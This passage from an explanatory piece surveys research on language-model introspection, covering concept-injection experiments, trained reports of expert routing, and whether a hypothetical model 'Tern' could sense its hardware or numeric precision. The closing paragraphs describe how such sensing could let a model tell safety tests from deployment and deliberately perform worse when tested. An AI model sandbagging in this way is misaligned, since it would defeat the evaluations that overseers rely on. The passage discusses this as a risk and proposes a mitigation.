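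Lindsey tested whether a model's reports about its internal states depend on those states by changing them directly. For example, Lindsey recorded how a model's activity differed between text in capital letters and ordinary text, added that difference to the model's activity in another conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced, noticed the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They could report the injection before the concept had influenced their words.

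Claude also seemed to use information about its earlier states without being directly asked to introspect. When Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into one of Claude's replies, Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activity, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Being able to tell its own words from inserted ones gives a model some knowledge of itself, but not of the machine it runs on.

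Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models:

| Model | Highest rate of noticing an injection | Highest rate of naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 runs without one. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald therefore call the ability content-agnostic, meaning the models can detect that something is unusual but can't tell what it is. They think the models' correct answers occur because the injection itself makes a model more likely to say the injected word.

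The experiment also shows that a model can pick up a signal without reporting it. In runs where the models denied noticing an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in the control runs. The later layers then suppressed this signal.

Injections also led to other false claims. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the more reliable layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of runs to feel that it had hands. But at the more reliable layers, such false claims were less common than reports of an injected thought, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the ability is real.

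With an ability like this, Tern might notice that something about its processing had changed, but not that it had moved from an H100 to an A100. The ability would also have to be far more sensitive, because the injections were strong artificial disturbances. The quantised models in Izawa and colleagues' study didn't reliably notice a lasting change to most of their weights. As future work, the researchers suggest training a model to remember its unquantised activity and report any departure from it, which might help with unfamiliar quantisation methods.

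### Reporting ordinary events inside the network

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) tested models' reports about their normal processing rather than about artificial disturbances. Proprioception lets people know where their limbs are without looking. Geiping uses the word for a model's trained ability to report internal facts that an outsider can check.

Many of these facts concern mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. Geiping might ask which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Training compared the model's answer with the router's choice in that same run, because the routing changes as training adjusts the weights.

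After training, LFM2.5-8B, a small model with 32 experts in each of these layers, named the right expert in conversation about 70% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, and always naming the most common expert for that word and layer would be right 19% of the time. The model had therefore learned to use information about its own processing. It did much worse on some other questions, such as what share of the routing weight the top expert had received.

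One of Geiping's tests comes close to testing whether a model can sense its hardware. When two experts are almost tied, tiny rounding differences can determine which one the router ranks first. The order can change depending on whether the computer processes a conversation alone or together with others, even if the text is the same. In these cases, the trained model could name one of the two experts, but it could only guess which one the router had ranked first.

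This failure is striking because the rounding difference changed the same ranking that the model had trained to report. The difference came from how the software grouped conversations, but a different chip would also affect the router through small rounding differences. Geiping concludes that the model does not yet have this level of awareness.

### What training would connect a trace to a report

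Ordinary predictive training doesn't reward a model for reading such traces, because the next word of an old newspaper article is the same whether a chip adds up a sum to 0.99999994 or 0.99999905. A model also can't learn to tell traces apart unless they vary during training. If Tern trains on only one type of chip and in one number format, it has no differences to learn from, like the add-on trained on three identical copies. Thompson's evolved circuit exploited the physics of its chip without such variation, but it never had to recognise which chip it was on.

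Developers can deliberately supply both the variation and the reward, and it may not take much training. The add-on learned to report the number of bits in only about 600 steps. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which light additional training taught models to detect injected concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy. These models also named 71.2% of concepts that were not in their training. Developers might want a model to have such abilities because, as Izawa and colleagues suggest, a model that could sense its own state might help to detect tampering or unauthorised use.

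Training could also create the connection by accident. Suppose Tern practises arithmetic with reinforcement learning, half the time as a 16-bit model and half the time as a 4-bit model. The 16-bit version gets 1% of its answers wrong and the 4-bit version 5%. Tern loses 1 point for each mistake and 0.02 points for each answer it checks, and checking catches every mistake. Checking is worthwhile only for the 4-bit version. Tern would lose 0.02 points per answer if it always checked, but only 0.015 on average if it could sense its number format and checked only when it had 4 bits. Training would therefore slightly favour a Tern that could read the trace, even though nobody had asked it to report anything.

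This could make safety tests less reliable. Suppose the company tests the 16-bit Tern but gives its customers the cheaper 4-bit version. A Tern that could sense the difference would have a clue to whether it was in a test, and removing suspicious phrases from the test prompts would not hide the clue. Izawa and colleagues warn that such a model might deliberately perform worse in tests. The company could remove this particular clue by testing the version its customers use, on the same type of chip and with the same software.
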